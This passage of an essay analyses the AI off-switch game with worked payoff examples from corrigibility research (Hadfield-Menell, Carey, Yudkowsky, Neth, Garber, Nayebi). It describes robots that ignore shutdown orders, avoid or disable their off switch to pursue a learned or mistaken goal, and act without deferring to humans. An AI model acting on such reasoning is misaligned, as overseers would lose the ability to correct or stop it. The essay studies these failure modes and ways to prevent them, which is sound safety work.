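This break-even error rate equals the robot's own chance of being wrong if it acts. When a good plan gains as much as a bad one loses, and the robot gives the plan probability *p* of being good, acting is worth 10(2*p* − 1) and deferring is worth 10(*p* − *e*). Deferring is better than acting exactly when *p* is less than 1 − *e*. If the human is right 80 per cent of the time, the robot should therefore act if *p* is above 0.8, stop if it is below 0.2, and defer in between.

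So the robot, like the student who left choices to her teacher, defers because it expects the other judge to choose better. It stops deferring once it is confident enough, whether or not that confidence is justified. If it gives each plan a 0.9 probability of being good when only 60 per cent are, it will act and average 2, when deferring would have averaged 4.

Sometimes the robot is right not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. A toddler can't tell whether the car is driving badly, so the car shouldn't let the child switch it off.

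A possible disaster gives a confident robot more reason not to act alone. If a bad plan loses 100 instead of 10, and the human still errs 20 per cent of the time, acting is the best option only if the robot is more than about 97.6 per cent sure of the plan. If it is less than about 71 per cent sure, it should stop without asking, because the human might approve a disaster. Between those two levels, it should defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed that the human also makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Under their formula, someone who errs 20 per cent of the time when 10 units are at stake errs about once in a million when 100 are. This assumption seems too favourable to deference, since a disastrous plan can be as hard to recognise as a slightly harmful one. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops it and shows that, for any beliefs and any pattern of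 human error, the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

A designer can't solve the problem by making the robot as doubtful as possible. If 95 per cent of its plans are good but it gives each only a 0.6 probability of being good, it will always consult the human, who errs 20 per cent of the time. It will average 7.5, although it could have averaged 9 by acting without consulting.

### Deferring can require self-trust

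In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) examines an example from Russell in which Rob, an AI assistant, considers booking a hotel for Alice. Suppose Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking has an expected value of 40, and asking her first has an expected value of 40.5 if she knows what she wants. But Neth points out that Rob might mishear her. If Rob mistakes "yes" for "no", or the reverse, more than about 1.2 per cent of the time, Rob should book without asking.

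Neth also argues that the case for deferring depends on the agent's trust in its own later reasoning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to Good's theorem about the value of free information. That theorem assumes the agent is certain that it will update correctly on what it learns and then choose the best option. No physical agent can be certain of this, and exact updating is often too hard to compute. An agent with any doubt about its own updating should refuse free information in some situations, because it might misuse the information. Agents that follow other decision theories, such as Buchak's risk-weighted theory, also sometimes prefer not to learn.

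These doubts don't seem to affect the simplest version of the game, in which the human never errs. Her decision takes effect without further reasoning by the robot, and deferring is at least as good as the alternatives whatever the plan is worth, so a risk-weighted agent should defer too. Neth's argument matters when the human can err, or when the robot has to interpret her answer and then make the choice itself.

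### When the robot's goal contains a mistake

In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the general model behind the off-switch game, a robot has to learn a human's goal in order to serve it. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a robot that doesn't allow for a mistake its programmers made. The robot can take a safe option worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and only the human knows which. One robot in ten has a sign error in its goal, so it thinks the risky option is worth either 2 or 54.

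A faulty robot prefers the risky option whatever the human tells it. If she orders it to shut down, it infers that the option is probably worth 54 and goes ahead. Going ahead loses 50 in 5 per cent of games, or 2.5 per game on average. The other games can't make up for this, because no outcome is worth more than 2. Everyone would be better off without the robot, even though it is uncertain about the human's goal and treats her orders as evidence.

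Suppose the programmers build the robot so that it always obeys an order to shut down. The human can ask for the safe option and switch the robot off if it starts on the risky one. She gets 1 from a sound robot and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. But a faulty robot that can avoid the place where the switch works will do so. The programmers could remove this motive by giving the robot as much utility for shutting down as it would expect from continuing. But in Carey's example, even a trivial benefit from avoiding the switch, such as being able to reuse its parts, restores this motive.

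A robot that gave some probability to the sign error might listen to the human. But it would need similar doubts about every mistake that could matter, and Carey argues that reasoning about all of them is intractable. He also points out that people want an off switch for when everything else has gone wrong. He therefore favours a small shutdown module that programmers can verify separately, and a slight incentive for the robot to keep it.

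### Fully updated deference

Yudkowsky argues in *Problem of fully updated deference* that even a robot with suitable doubts about the right goal may resist being switched off. If humans know something about that goal that the robot doesn't, it has a reason to let them take over. But it may do better to stay on, learn what they know by observing them, and then pursue the goal itself. Once it has learned everything it can, it has no reason to defer. If it can foresee this, it has a reason to protect itself now.

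In the earlier example, suppose the robot could disable its switch and then, by giving up 1 unit of value, find out for certain whether its plan is good. That would be worth 6 − 1 = 5, more than the 4 it expects from deferring to a human who errs 20 per cent of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that other sources of information could have this effect. Deferring to a human who never errs would be worth the full 6, so in a single round the robot has this motive to disable its switch only if it thinks she might be wrong.

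In a longer game, a robot can have another reason to ignore a shutdown order. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* describes a robot that proposes an action in the first of 100 rounds and is ordered to shut down. The robot learns from the order that the action was bad, but it stays on because it can still propose something better in the other 99 rounds. The post's remedy is to let the human also answer "wait". If she chooses "shut down" instead, the robot learns that she doesn't want its other proposals either.

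Making human behaviour harder to interpret wouldn't solve Yudkowsky's problem. If the robot can't learn about the right goal from what people do, it learns nothing about that goal from their attempts to switch it off. And if no evidence could settle its remaining doubts, it will average over the goals it considers possible and behave as if it had a fixed goal.

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) reports a short debate on this between Russell and Yudkowsky. Russell replied that staying on to observe is itself a plan, and the human might object to it if, for example, the robot is blocking a railway line. Unless observing is certain to be harmless, the robot should ask about that too. This reply works only if the human rarely errs. If the stakes are equal, a robot that is 95 per cent sure that observing is harmless has no reason to ask someone who is wrong 20 per cent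 of the time.

Russell also argued that the robot could become certain of a terrible goal only if its designers had excluded the right one from the start. If they had excluded it but allowed a goal that was only 0.1 per cent different, he said, people would still get at least 99.9 per cent of the possible value. Yudkowsky answered that the robot will stop asking long before it is certain, as soon as it expects to lose more than it gains by gathering further evidence. He also thinks that any rule people can now state for learning human values would give the robot a goal far from those values. A robot with a perfect rule still wouldn't let anyone use the switch, but nobody would need to use it.

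The essay concludes that they disagree about whether the robot could end up with a wrong model of human values that nothing can correct. If it could, it would stop deferring when people most needed it to, as Carey's faulty robot does. Otherwise, the loss of deference would do little harm.

To prevent this, the robot would have to expect its own conclusions about the right goal to be wrong even after it had allowed for that expectation. Yudkowsky compares this to the decision problem Death in Damascus, though only as a direction for research. A man must stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death, an excellent predictor, has told him that he will die in whichever city he chooses. A robot that expected to be wrong whatever it concluded about its goal might see shutting down as the only way out. But its belief would resemble that of the anti-expert, who can't coherently both know her present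 opinions and consider most of them wrong.

### When the human and the robot see different things

In the cases so far, the robot disobeyed because it thought the human might err or because its own goal was wrong. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) show in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* that the robot may act without deferring to the human even if she is perfectly rational and they want exactly the same thing.

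In their main example, a human wants to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the robot knows whether the code it has is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0. Running it is worth:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

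If the robot always defers, the human learns nothing about the code from being asked. With version 1.0, she expects running the code to be worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1, so she refuses. With version 2.0, she expects it to be worth (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, so she agrees. Each version occurs half the time and refusing is worth 0, so the average payoff is 1.

The robot and the human do better if the robot runs legacy code without asking and defers only when the code is modern. The payoffs are then +3 and −1 for legacy code, and 0 and +5 for modern code, which average 1.75. Running legacy code without asking loses 1 on version 2.0 but gains 3 on version 1.0, where the human would have refused it.

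Garber and colleagues prove that if the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows, the robot can always defer without losing anything. The robot never needs to defer if it knows everything relevant that the human knows. Telling the human more can make the robot defer less. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the robot always defers if the human sees only the first digit of the version number, but if she sees the whole number, the best policy is for the robot to run one type of code without asking.

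Letting the robot send a few messages can also make it defer less. But if it can describe everything it sees, the human can make every decision herself. In the first example, she would then refuse both harmful combinations, and she and the robot would average 2.

In these results, the robot sometimes acts alone under the best pair of policies for a shared goal. Garber and colleagues argue that this can still matter because the payoffs may not capture everything the human cares about. She might want to keep the final decision even if that lowers the average payoff from 1.75 to 1.

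### Deference by calculation and deference by constraint

A designer who wants the human to keep that decision can build deference into the robot's goal. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives a robot five aims in order of priority: deferring to the human, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. He weights them so that no gain on the task can outweigh the aims above it.

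Suppose the robot gets 100 for deferring and −100 for acting alone or switching itself off, while its plan is worth between −10 and 10. Acting alone can improve the result of the plan by at most 20 but loses the robot 200, so it always defers. It still maximises expected utility, but its deference no longer depends on its estimates of the plan or the human. Nayebi proves that this also holds in one round of the partially observable game. He also extends a weaker guarantee to longer games in which the robot builds successors, and bounds the probability of a violation if the robot has learned its aims slightly wrongly.

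A robot that always defers to the human can still produce bad results, because the human may approve harmful plans. Nayebi shows that the robot does no harm on average if the human switches it off whenever she expects its plan to be worse than stopping, and if stopping is not itself harmful on average. The programmers must still specify the priorities correctly. *The Shutdown Problem* proves that agents meeting some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to prevent their off switch from being pressed, or to cause it to be pressed, and that more patient agents will sacrifice more to do so.

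Training might also produce deference. *The Veto Variable* (2026) discusses Christiano's proposal that rewarding deference and penalising attempts to avoid shutdown could make deference a stable trait. The approach might fail in situations unlike those in training.

Suppose a robot is 95 per cent sure that each of its plans is good, and its human overseer judges plans correctly 80 per cent of the time. A good plan gains 10, a bad one loses 10, and a blocked one gains nothing. A robot that maximises expected utility will act without deferring to the human, because it expects to average 9 by acting and 7.5 by deferring. Those averages are correct if its confidence is justified. But if a fault means that only 40 per cent of its plans are good, acting averages −2 and deferring averages 2. A rule that makes the robot defer therefore loses 1.5 per plan with a sound robot and gains 4 with a faulty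 one, so a designer should prefer the rule if the probability of a fault is above about 27 per cent.

If the robot also thought it had a 27 per cent chance of having the fault, its overall confidence in each plan would fall to 80 per cent, and it would be indifferent between acting and deferring. At any higher probability, it would defer even without the constraint. The constraint therefore changes what the robot does only if the robot and its designer disagree about how reliable the robot is. It is useful when the designer is right, especially when the fault that spoils the robot's plans also prevents the robot from recognising that it might be faulty.
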